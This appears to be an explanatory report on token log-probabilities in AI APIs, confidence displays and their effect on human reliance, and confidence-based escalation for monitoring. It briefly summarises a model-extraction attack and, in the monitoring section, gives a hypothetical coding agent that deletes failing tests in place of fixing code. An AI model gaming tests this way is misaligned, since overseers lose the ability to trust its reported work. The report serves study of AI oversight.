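APIs usually give a log-probability, or logprob, which is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. A probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, and a probability of 0.40 has a logprob of −0.92. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, as of 25 November 2026, developers have to request logprobs and can get them for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Availability depends on the model and its "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

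OpenAI's documentation page *Using GPT-5.2* lists logprobs as available only at a reasoning effort of "none", which was that model's default. Requests for logprobs fail at any other setting or with the original GPT-5 models. Earlier in 2026, developers described the same restriction in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. One quoted an error message showing that the API rejected logprobs requests for reasoning models, and others got logprobs from several GPT-5 versions with reasoning switched off.

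The GPT-6 family has the same rule, so developers can get logprobs only by switching reasoning off, which its strongest models don't allow. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of 25 November 2026, tells developers to remove logprobs from their requests unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms in its 3 September entry that GPT-6 Astra does not support logprobs. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, as of 22 November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject "none", so if the same rule applies, they don't return logprobs either.

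Some of the problems reported on the forum don't follow from any documented rule. Requests for two or more alternatives caused server errors on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 but worked on GPT-5.1. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer got nine logprobs with a plain reply from GPT-5.1 but none after requiring a fixed data format. These look like faults, and a later post reported that GPT-5.4 had started returning 20 alternatives. They still matter to developers, because software that sorts messages into categories often needs both a fixed format and a confidence for each label.

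OpenAI doesn't show the raw reasoning of its hosted models. Developers can ask for a summary, and the API can also return the reasoning in encrypted form so the model can reuse it in a later request. OpenAI charges for the hidden reasoning tokens and reports how many there were.

### Anthropic, Google and open-weight models

Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's API. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, as of 23 October 2026, lists the logprobs settings as "ignored", so a request that uses them succeeds but returns no probabilities. A program that replaced the missing logprob with 0 would treat every token as certain. The page refers developers to Anthropic's native API for several missing features, including summaries of Claude's reasoning, but logprobs aren't among them. The compatible interface also returns just one answer per request, so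 measuring agreement over ten answers takes ten requests.

Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced logprobs for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers. Google Cloud's reference pages describe a response that includes the chosen token and the top alternatives at each step, and the software library LangChain lists the permitted range as 1 to 20 alternatives. Google also introduced summaries of Gemini's reasoning in 2025.

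Developers have found access to Google's logprobs unreliable. One reported in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that access came and went between Google's two APIs for almost a year. Another reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer interface lacked the logprobs settings. These are individual reports, and many of the complaints on Google's forum concern models it has since replaced, so they are weak evidence about Gemini 4.

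Users can run an open-weight model on their own computers and read the whole distribution. Companies that host open models set their own limits. In an older example, Anyscale allowed up to five alternatives per token, according to its *Output log probabilities*. Users of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, can also read its raw chain of thought. OpenAI says in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* that its hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

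| Model and interface | Token probabilities | Alternatives per token | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None | Summary on request |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Up to 20 | Summary on request |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No | None | Summary through the native API only |
| Gemini, through Vertex AI | For supported models | Up to 20 | Summary |
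| gpt-oss on the user's own computer | Yes | Whole vocabulary | Raw text |

### One answer, many chains of thought

There is a good technical reason to treat reasoning models differently, because the probability of the final answer mostly reflects the reasoning that came before it. A user who wants to know how sure the model is about a question x needs the probability of the answer a over all the chains of thought r that the model might have written:

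$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose 60% of a model's chains of thought lead to "Kennedy" and 40% to "Nixon", and after each chain the model gives its conclusion a probability of 0.99 and the other name 0.01. An API that returned the final token's probability would show 0.99 every time, even to the 40% of users who were told "Nixon", but the probability of "Kennedy" over all chains is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60.

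No provider can compute this sum exactly, because there are too many possible chains. A provider or a customer can estimate it by running the model several times, but this is expensive. At OpenAI's price of $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, one 5,000-token answer costs $0.05 and ten cost $0.50.

The probabilities of the reasoning tokens might show where the model was about equally likely to take either of two approaches. But a list of those tokens and their probabilities would also reveal the raw reasoning, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't want to show.

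OpenAI may have had these problems in mind, since its rule for GPT-6 also removes temperature and a second sampling setting whenever reasoning is on. Those settings would be much less useful than logprobs to someone trying to copy the model, so the rule looks partly like a general restriction on reasoning models. This is an inference, because OpenAI gives no reason for the rule in its documentation.

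### Stated reasons and inferred ones

OpenAI has only briefly explained why it hides raw reasoning. Its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that the company shows only summaries of o3 and o4-mini's reasoning "for safety". When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it also cited competitive advantage. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train on the reasoning, and objected that developers could no longer see how a model had handled their prompts.

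OpenAI's current guide supports that reading. If a customer switches to another model family or organisation mid-conversation, the API drops the stored reasoning, which OpenAI describes as one of its safeguards against distillation (training one model on another's outputs). This shows that OpenAI is concerned about copying, although the safeguard only limits the reuse of encrypted reasoning and doesn't explain why OpenAI hides the text.

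The documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic states the limits on token probabilities but doesn't explain them. One user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* speculated that OpenAI had already been altering its logprobs to hide special tokens before it dropped the logprobs.

The best evidence for a security motive comes from an earlier episode. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that outsiders could use the probabilities from a commercial API to learn details of a proprietary model. For less than $20, the attack recovered the final layer and width of two small OpenAI models, but not the rest of either model. The researchers informed the providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs.

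Probabilities also make a model's behaviour easier to copy. Someone with only sampled text would need about 2,460 samples to estimate a probability of 0.44 with a standard error of 0.01, whereas an API that returns logprobs gives it in one response. A competitor can still train on plain text, so withholding the probabilities makes copying harder but does not prevent it.

Security probably isn't the only reason for OpenAI's rule. If OpenAI considered any leak unacceptable, it would not offer up to 20 alternatives for GPT-6 Luna and two other current models. It may accept the risk for its cheaper models but not for its best ones. However, the rule would be the same if the only problem were that probabilities are hard to define for reasoning models.

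Providers may also hold back probabilities because storing and sending them costs money, even though the network computes them anyway. A 500-token answer with 20 alternatives per token comes with 10,000 probabilities. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the full distributions for the same answer would contain 100 million. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer using an older Gemini model reported reaching a daily limit on requests with logprobs after three calls. Google could have set the limit to save money or to make extraction harder, but the error message didn't include a reason.

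Providers may also worry that users will misread the figures. Dong's announcement makes this mistake when it says that, with logprobs, Gemini's reasoning is "no longer a black box". Logprobs show which other tokens the model might have written, but not why one token was more probable than another.

### What outsiders lose

Without probabilities, outsiders can check less of a model's calibration. The charts showing that post-training had harmed GPT-4's calibration came from OpenAI, and Müller and colleagues had to use open models to repeat the comparison. For GPT-6 Astra, outside researchers can test only stated confidence and sample agreement, and they can't choose the sampling temperature. These limits matter more because developers publish few calibration results of their own.

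Many users want a cheap way to decide which answers to reject. The developer who started the thread about GPT-5 had used logprobs to judge how far to trust answers based on retrieved documents, but lost them when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. Repeated sampling could replace logprobs, but it costs much more.

In its documentation for speech transcription, Microsoft offers logprobs "to understand the model's confidence". A low value can mark a word to check against the recording. OpenAI plans to shut down three of the four supported models on its own API in February 2027.

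Probabilities would also make experiments easier to repeat. Two researchers who sample the same model can get different answers by chance, but its probabilities after a fixed prompt should be nearly the same each time. A sudden change in those probabilities would suggest the provider had changed the model. OpenAI regularly updates the model behind its "chat-latest" name, and someone reading only a few sampled answers could easily miss a small change.

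Perhaps the best argument for releasing token probabilities is that they don't depend on what a model writes about its own confidence. After Damani and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, its token probabilities still helped to identify errors, but its stated confidence did not. Users who received only the model's text would have lacked the better signal.

This argument is weaker for models that reason at length, because the probability of the final answer may be a poor measure of their uncertainty. Releasing these models' logprobs in the current format would help less than supporters might expect, and a confidence score based on several chains of thought would be more useful.

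### Releasing part of the information

Providers don't have to choose between full distributions and plain text. Some of the designs below already exist.

| Design | What a user gains | What an overseer gains | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few top alternatives | The runner-up and its probability | Near-ties, and a limit on how likely any unlisted token was | Precise values that help with copying and extraction |
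| Rounded values | Nearly the same help with everyday decisions | A coarse ranking, with little about rare actions | Less about the network, but still a lot about its behaviour |
| One calibrated score per answer | A single figure to act on | A way to choose which answers to inspect | Which answers are worth copying |
| Probabilities for auditors only | No direct benefit | The full distribution | Nothing to the public, unless an auditor leaks it |

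OpenAI and Google offer **a few top alternatives** for some models. In the example of the damaged parcel, the top two would be a refund at 0.64 and a replacement at 0.21. The user would know that the remaining options shared 0.15, but not what they were. An overseer can also work out an upper limit on the probability of any unlisted token. If the twentieth alternative on a list has a probability of 0.001, no unlisted token can have a higher one, though its probability could be 0.0005 or one in a billion.

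That reasoning assumes the provider returns the model's actual probabilities. In *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, a forum user wrote that OpenAI removes special tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities, and that the returned probabilities can add up to more than 1. If this is right, the limit is only approximate. Providers could settle the question by documenting any changes they make to the probabilities.

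**Rounded values.** Rounding to the nearest 0.05 would turn the four parcel probabilities of 0.64, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.04 into 0.65, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Few customer-service decisions would change. Recovering details of the network depends on precise values, so rounding should make that harder. Rounding is a weaker defence against copying the model's behaviour, because the rounded values are still within 0.025 of the originals, and a copier who had only sampled text would need about 370 draws to estimate the refund's probability that precisely.

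Rounding also removes small probabilities, which an auditor may care about most. Any action with a probability below 0.025 would appear as zero. A provider could avoid this by rounding the logarithm instead, for example to the nearest power of ten. A probability of 0.0004 would then appear as 0.001, which is inaccurate but clearly different from one in a million.

Google Cloud already returns one score per answer, the average logprob of its tokens, and describes it as a way to compare the quality of answers of different lengths. Like any length-normalised score, it can hide a low probability on the one token that matters, such as the year of a treaty.

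A calibrated score would instead estimate the chance that the answer is right. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, returns something close to this. A customer can ask whether a study will appear in a peer-reviewed journal if its authors receive no grant, $300,000 or $2 million, and the service gives a probability for each case. OpenAI's Decisions API, which became generally available in October 2026, would suit such scores because it returns answers of a fixed type. The changelog entries describe the answers but don't mention a confidence score.

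This design suits reasoning models best, because the provider can use signals that it doesn't release. The provider could compare several chains of thought, or train a separate classifier to predict errors, as Damani and colleagues did. Customers could test the score against their own verified answers, and would need to, because a score calibrated on the provider's tasks may be wrong on theirs. The score also leaks less than a list of alternatives, though someone copying the model could still use it to train only on the highest-scoring answers.

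Providers could give the full probability distribution only to approved auditors, under a confidentiality agreement. Existing rules on computing power don't entitle auditors to it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews rules such as the threshold in the EU AI Act, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and finds that the thresholds attach no obligations to inference, the running of a trained model. Ansari also warns that monitoring individual queries raises sharper privacy problems than monitoring training, because the records concern what users asked.

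A provider could limit both risks with an approach similar to OpenAI's encrypted reasoning. It could attach encrypted probabilities to each answer, have the customer store them and give the key only to an auditor. The auditor could then examine a disputed answer without collecting everyone's queries. A dishonest provider could encrypt false values, so the auditor would also need to rerun some of the prompts on the same model and compare the results.

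## What do people do when they are shown a model's uncertainty?

A confidence display helps people only if it moves them toward appropriate reliance, which means accepting a model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Some displays just make people more cautious about every answer, which is easy to mistake for better judgement.

### Less trust or better judgement

Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions with a model's help. The model is right a share q of the time, and people accept a share a_R of its right answers and a_W of its wrong ones. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, so people's accuracy is

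$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a_R + (1-q)(1-a_W)$$

If half of the model's answers are right, a person's accuracy is 0.5 + (a_R − a_W)/2, so it depends only on the gap between the rates at which they accept right and wrong answers. Someone who accepts 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones will be right 60% of the time. A warning on every answer might lower both rates by 20 points, which would leave accuracy at 60%. A warning that lowered only the acceptance of wrong answers by 20 points would raise accuracy to 70%.

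General distrust lowers people's accuracy more when the model is usually right. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the same person starts at 76% accuracy, and the warning on every answer lowers this to 60%. Accepting every answer would give 90%. In most of the experiments below, at least half of the model's answers were wrong, so rejecting an answer hurt people's accuracy less than it would with a more accurate model.

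### What "85% confident" means to a reader

People tend to overestimate how often a model's answers are right when its uncertainty isn't shown. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and others found this in people who read answers with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

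People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though a number seems more precise than wording. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight US chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some thought the percentage was the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

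Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used chatbots at least once a month. For health and medical advice, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. But asking the chatbot for a confidence level was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or read the sources the chatbot gave.

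In one experiment, 5,151 US adults each saw a screenshot of a chatbot exchange about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or finding the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong, and it came with no indicator, a high or low confidence label, a more prominent version of the label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with confident or hedged wording. The researchers chose the confidence levels independently of whether the answer was right, so the indicators could not help participants judge it.

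The confidence levels shown were arbitrary, but they affected people's accuracy ratings about as much as whether the answer was true. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, the average rating was 3.77 out of 5 for high confidence and 3.62 for low. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62.

Differences between the types of indicator were small. Most of the people interviewed preferred percentages to labels, but in the experiment percentages produced the least trust and labels the most, a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, while correctness changed it by almost two standard deviations. This result is weaker evidence against indicators than it sounds, because people need them before they know whether an answer is right.

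Trust also fell more after high-confidence indicators (0.57 points) than after low-confidence ones (0.41 points). Warren and colleagues conclude that people judge confident errors especially harshly. But some of the difference may arise because people who saw high confidence probably trusted the answer more to begin with.

### Marking words, steps or whole answers

A long answer can contain both well-known facts and guesses, so showing uncertainty in more detail might help people find the weak parts. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 US adults. Nearly all had a degree, and none worked in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of responses from GPT-4o-mini. Four of the responses were right and four were wrong. People could follow links in the response or search the web before deciding.

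Everyone read the same responses, but each group of 48 saw a different display. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw words shaded red, with darker shades for lower token probabilities. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning steps with a score for each, and the last saw a bar with one score for the whole answer. The model itself had stated the scores for the steps and the whole answer.

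| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |

Shading words by token probability raised people's overall agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. They accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, by almost the same amount, so their accuracy didn't improve. This may be because most words in a fluent wrong answer are easy to predict, so most of the text has little or no shading and looks safe, while a dark word may be dark only because the model could have phrased the same thing differently. Some people used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

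When people saw scores for each step, agreement stayed about the same, but they searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% without a display. They also followed fewer links, though the size of that drop is uncertain because the paper's analyses give different click rates. They more often said they had relied on the AI's answer, and they were less confident in their own answers (3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25). They seem to have used the diagram in place of outside evidence.

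None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, including the low figure for a single score. Villavicencio and colleagues planned the study to detect fairly large effects, so it can't rule out a gain or loss of a few points.

The study also can't show that the level of detail caused the differences, because each display used a different score and design. The researchers defend this as realistic, since developers would use different methods at each level. They didn't correct the scores for overconfidence, so better-calibrated scores might have had different effects.

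### Hedges

Phrases such as "I'm not sure" can have much larger effects than the labels in the screenshot experiment. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) recorded how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases.

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
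| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" sound alike, but their percentages differ by 32 points. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so smaller differences may be due to chance. People also treat "I'm not sure" almost as if it meant "don't use this answer", which is much too strong a reaction if the model is still right half the time.

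Whether a hedge is in the first person also matters. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and others, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") made people less likely to agree with the system and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises the experiment as showing no gain in accuracy, but the abstract of Kim and others' paper reports one.

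Hedges don't translate reliably between languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) studied 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. They read only the start of the model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves.

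People relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in the other languages. When prompted to express its certainty, GPT-4o hedged most of its Japanese answers but few of its English ones. Japanese readers discounted these hedges, so the extra hedging protected them less than it should have.

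Rathi and colleagues estimated the overall risk by multiplying how often people relied on strong wording by how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used such wording. The result was 7.5% for English and 11.7% for Japanese. They did not observe these rates directly. The two inputs came from different sets of questions, and the calculation assumes that people rely on strong wording equally often whether the answer is right or wrong.

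People also relied on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. A model that hedges only some of its answers therefore makes the others look reliable.

### A poor display or a poor signal?

We can't tell from most of these experiments whether a display failed or worked but showed a bad score. Poelitz and colleagues separated the two by keeping a hedge's wording the same and changing how they chose where to put it.

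The experiment used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person who couldn't see the pieces or the board told GPT-4.1 which pieces to place. Instructions such as "the pink piece" were often ambiguous, and the model picked the right piece only 36% of the time. 210 UK adults read the recordings from the point of view of the person giving instructions. After each move, they decided whether to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The five versions of the experiment differed in the model's message and in whether participants could see the board.

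| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

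With the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. When the researchers added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, people judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board. When the researchers instead placed the same hedges according to the model's uncertainty, most of the benefit disappeared. The gap was smaller than with the description alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

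The model placed its hedges on these moves little better than at random. It put 69% of them on wrong moves, but about 64% of all moves were wrong. People's acceptance of right moves fell from 87% to 49% when the model hedged them. Their acceptance of wrong moves rose from 56% to 62% when the model didn't hedge them, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as reassurance.

Hedging only the wrong moves shows how much a display could help, but no product could do this because it requires knowing the right answer in advance. The precise description is more practical. It lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely changed acceptance of right ones. It included no information about confidence, but it let people compare what the model had done with what they had asked for.

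A score can also be informative but badly calibrated. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct such a score. They showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim. Each colour had the same number of dots, so people could judge the claim only from the confidence. After each of 50 trials, they were told whether they had judged the claim correctly.

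| The AI's confidence was | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Centred around 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People corrected almost completely for overconfidence and underconfidence. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for, and 44% of the people shown it never got much better than chance.

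Li and Steyvers model this learning with two quantities. If c is the AI's confidence and v is the probability that a person gives to the AI being right, then

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + k\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and k is how strongly they respond to changes in its confidence. After each trial, both values shift in proportion to how surprising the result was. The starting values averaged b = 0.60 and k = 0.69. A person with these values treats a confidence of 90% as 89%, 50% as 65% and 10% as 29%. People differed widely, but on average newcomers seem to take high confidence almost literally and discount low confidence too little.

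The experiment suggests that people can correct for a score's miscalibration if they get enough feedback, but can't extract information that the score doesn't contain. However, the dots task was unusually favourable. A person who made the best use of the confidence would have been right 97% of the time, far more often than the scores of real language models allow. Chatbot users also seldom find out straight away whether an answer was right.

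### Giving people something to check

Showing people evidence they can inspect may help more than showing them a confidence score. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional assistant. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer appeared either by itself or with an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

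| The answer came with | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who had no help accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made people's reliance more appropriate by increasing acceptance of right answers and reducing acceptance of wrong ones.

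Most people (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When the assistant was wrong, those who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not have caused the whole difference. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every link a chatbot provides.

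Contradictions within an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers. In one answer, the assistant said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had such contradictions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

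Another option is to show people several answers to the same question, so that they can see the disagreement. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed 19 people at a university a single GPT-4 answer, a set of ten answers, and a set of ten with similar passages highlighted. They found no significant overall effect on trust, workload or how human the model seemed, but with so few people they could have missed a substantial effect.

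In interviews, people drew opposite conclusions from seeing a model give many different answers. One said this showed that the model had "no idea what it's talking about", while another thought the variety made it seem more knowledgeable. A third person saw the same main answer ten times and concluded that the model might be using a reliable source.

That last inference is risky because models can repeat the same error. One question was a puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, the youngest in her family, but eight of the ten answers printed in the paper begin by naming Keira, the oldest in hers. Two of those eight later say that Clarissa has an elder brother. Someone who only counted opening sentences would have confidently chosen Keira, but might have noticed the contradiction by reading the reasoning.

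Outside the laboratory, people see few sources in chatbot answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. In 368,644 of them, the user replied to a claim that could be checked. Of these, the chatbot gave a web address in 1.3% and mentioned research, experts or another authority in about 32%, although the method for detecting such mentions had many false positives.

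Users replied to hedged and unhedged answers in much the same way. After a hedged answer, the odds of asking for evidence rather than accepting the answer were about 10% higher, and the odds of disputing it were 4% higher. These are only associations, and the records don't show whether users checked the answers elsewhere.

### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in signal quality explain much of the disagreement. Hedges worked well when researchers placed them on known errors and poorly when the hedges were based on a model's weak uncertainty estimate. The screenshot experiment used arbitrary labels and the medical study used uncorrected scores, so neither tested the effect of a good signal. Both do show that people respond to confidence displays even when the displays are unreliable.

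Tasks also differ in how much people can do with a warning. In the puzzle game, people knew which piece they had asked for and could compare it with the description. In the medical study, a warning gave participants a reason to be careful but didn't help them find the answer. One participant reported checking carefully on the web and being very confident, yet got only half the questions right.

High stakes seem to make people warier but no better at using a model's confidence. Warren and colleagues found that people rated medical answers as less accurate than gardening or mathematics answers, but the difference in ratings between high-confidence and low-confidence answers did not change significantly with the topic. Many of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants already distrusted AI on medical questions, even in the group without a display. The stakes in all of these experiments were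 hypothetical, since no participant's own treatment or diagnosis depended on the answers.

Finally, researchers measure different outcomes. Shading words looks successful if the goal is to get people to accept a model's answers, but not if the goal is accuracy. People in the medical study searched the web less, which would be a benefit if the display had already identified the errors, but they accepted about as many wrong answers as before. A study that reports only trust or agreement can't show whether people's judgement improved.

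### Choosing a display

A number best suits people who use the same system repeatedly and find out how its answers turned out, such as staff who sort support tickets, because they can learn how often its 80% answers are right. For occasional users, there's little evidence that a percentage works better than a word. A product that shows a percentage should explain what it means, for example "about 8 in 10 answers with this score were right". That wording addresses the confusion in the interviews, but none of these experiments tested it.

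Hedges have the best support among the displays for ordinary readers, provided they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. Hedging every answer would mostly reduce trust in general. First-person wording seems to work better than impersonal wording. A developer should set the threshold for hedging using the model's actual errors and test the phrases separately in each language.

Highlighting every word by its token probability is the hardest display to justify, because it led people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Highlighting may still work when the score measures something the reader needs to know. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which programmers finished faster when the display marked the code they were likely to edit. Marking doubtful claims would be a natural equivalent for factual answers, but the medical study suggests that a detailed display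 can also discourage people from checking outside sources.

Source links have the clearest evidence of helping people both trust correct answers and doubt wrong ones. Because most people don't click them, a product should show the relevant passage next to the claim. Interviewees preferred this to a bare link, and seeing the passage makes it easier to notice when the source doesn't support the claim.

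The evidence on abstention is the weakest, because none of these experiments tested a model that declined to answer when it was unsure. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, the odds that users disputed a response rather than accepted it were about twice as high after a refusal, and almost three times as high when users were looking for information. But many of those refusals may have had nothing to do with uncertainty. Abstaining prevents people from accepting a wrong answer, but it also withholds right answers, whereas a hedged answer with a source gives people something to check. A model that abstained based on a signal as weak as the one in the puzzle game would withhold right answers almost as often as wrong ones.

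## What can monitors and auditors do with probabilities?

A company that runs a model may have thousands of outputs a day but only enough staff to check a small share. It can choose which ones to check by looking at how confident the model was in each output. If a second model monitors the first, the company can also look at how confident the monitor is in its verdict.

A model's confidence in its output helps to find errors, but it doesn't reveal intent. A model that misreads a blurred invoice will often spread its probability over several amounts. But a coding agent that has learned to delete failing tests instead of fixing the code may give the deletion a probability of 0.99, because that is what it reliably does. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies.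 Of these, low confidence is mainly evidence of mistakes.

### When to send a decision to a person

Suppose a decision has a probability p of being right, an error costs L, and a review costs r and catches every error. Acting without review then has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, so review is cheaper when

$$(1-p)L > r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 1 - \frac{r}{L}$$

If a wrong decision loses $50 and a review costs $2, a person should check every decision with less than a 96% chance of being right. A decision with a 95% chance of being right has an expected loss of $2.50, which is more than the review costs.

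The rule works only if p is accurate. Suppose a model outputs 0.97 for a group of refund decisions, but only 85% of them are right. The company skips the review and loses 0.15 × $50 = $7.50 per refund on average, $5.50 more than it would have spent on checking. Underconfidence costs the company less in this example. If the model outputs 0.90 for decisions that are right 99% of the time, the company pays $2 per review to avoid an expected loss of $0.50.

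DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that 1 − r/L is the only threshold that minimises expected cost when confidence is calibrated, and that any constant bias in the confidence raises the cost. We can also work out by how much. Write τ for the threshold. Skipping a review when p is below τ wastes (1 − p)L − r, which equals L(τ − p). A model that overstates its confidence by μ causes this waste for every case with p between τ − μ and τ. If cases are spread evenly over that range with density f, the average waste is

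$$\int_{\tau-\mu}^{\tau} L(\tau-p)\,f\,dp = \tfrac{1}{2} f L \mu^2$$

A bias of 0.10 therefore causes 25 times as much loss as a bias of 0.02, and a developer can usually tolerate a small calibration error.

If reviewers catch only a share d of the errors, the threshold becomes 1 − r/(dL). When they catch half, it falls from 0.96 to 0.92, so less reliable reviewers should get fewer cases.

Checking each step against the threshold isn't enough for an agent that takes many steps. Twenty steps that each have a 0.98 chance of being right would all pass, but the chance that all twenty are right is only 0.67 if the errors are independent. If any error ruins the task, the expected loss is about $16.60. But an agent's errors may not be independent. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that an overconfident mistake in one component passes directly into later steps.

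### Escalation in practice

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models escalate sensibly without being trained to. Eight models predicted hotel cancellations, loan approvals, film preferences and whether people would call a comment toxic. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate it to a person. Most prompts included the accuracy of a simple decision rule on similar cases, so the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. That accuracy was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% or more for four other models, including GPT-5-nano from the same family.

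When the prompt gave no accuracy figure, in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition the model escalated as if it were more accurate than it was. This measures confidence indirectly and assumes that a model uses its own accuracy estimate in the same way as a figure in the prompt.

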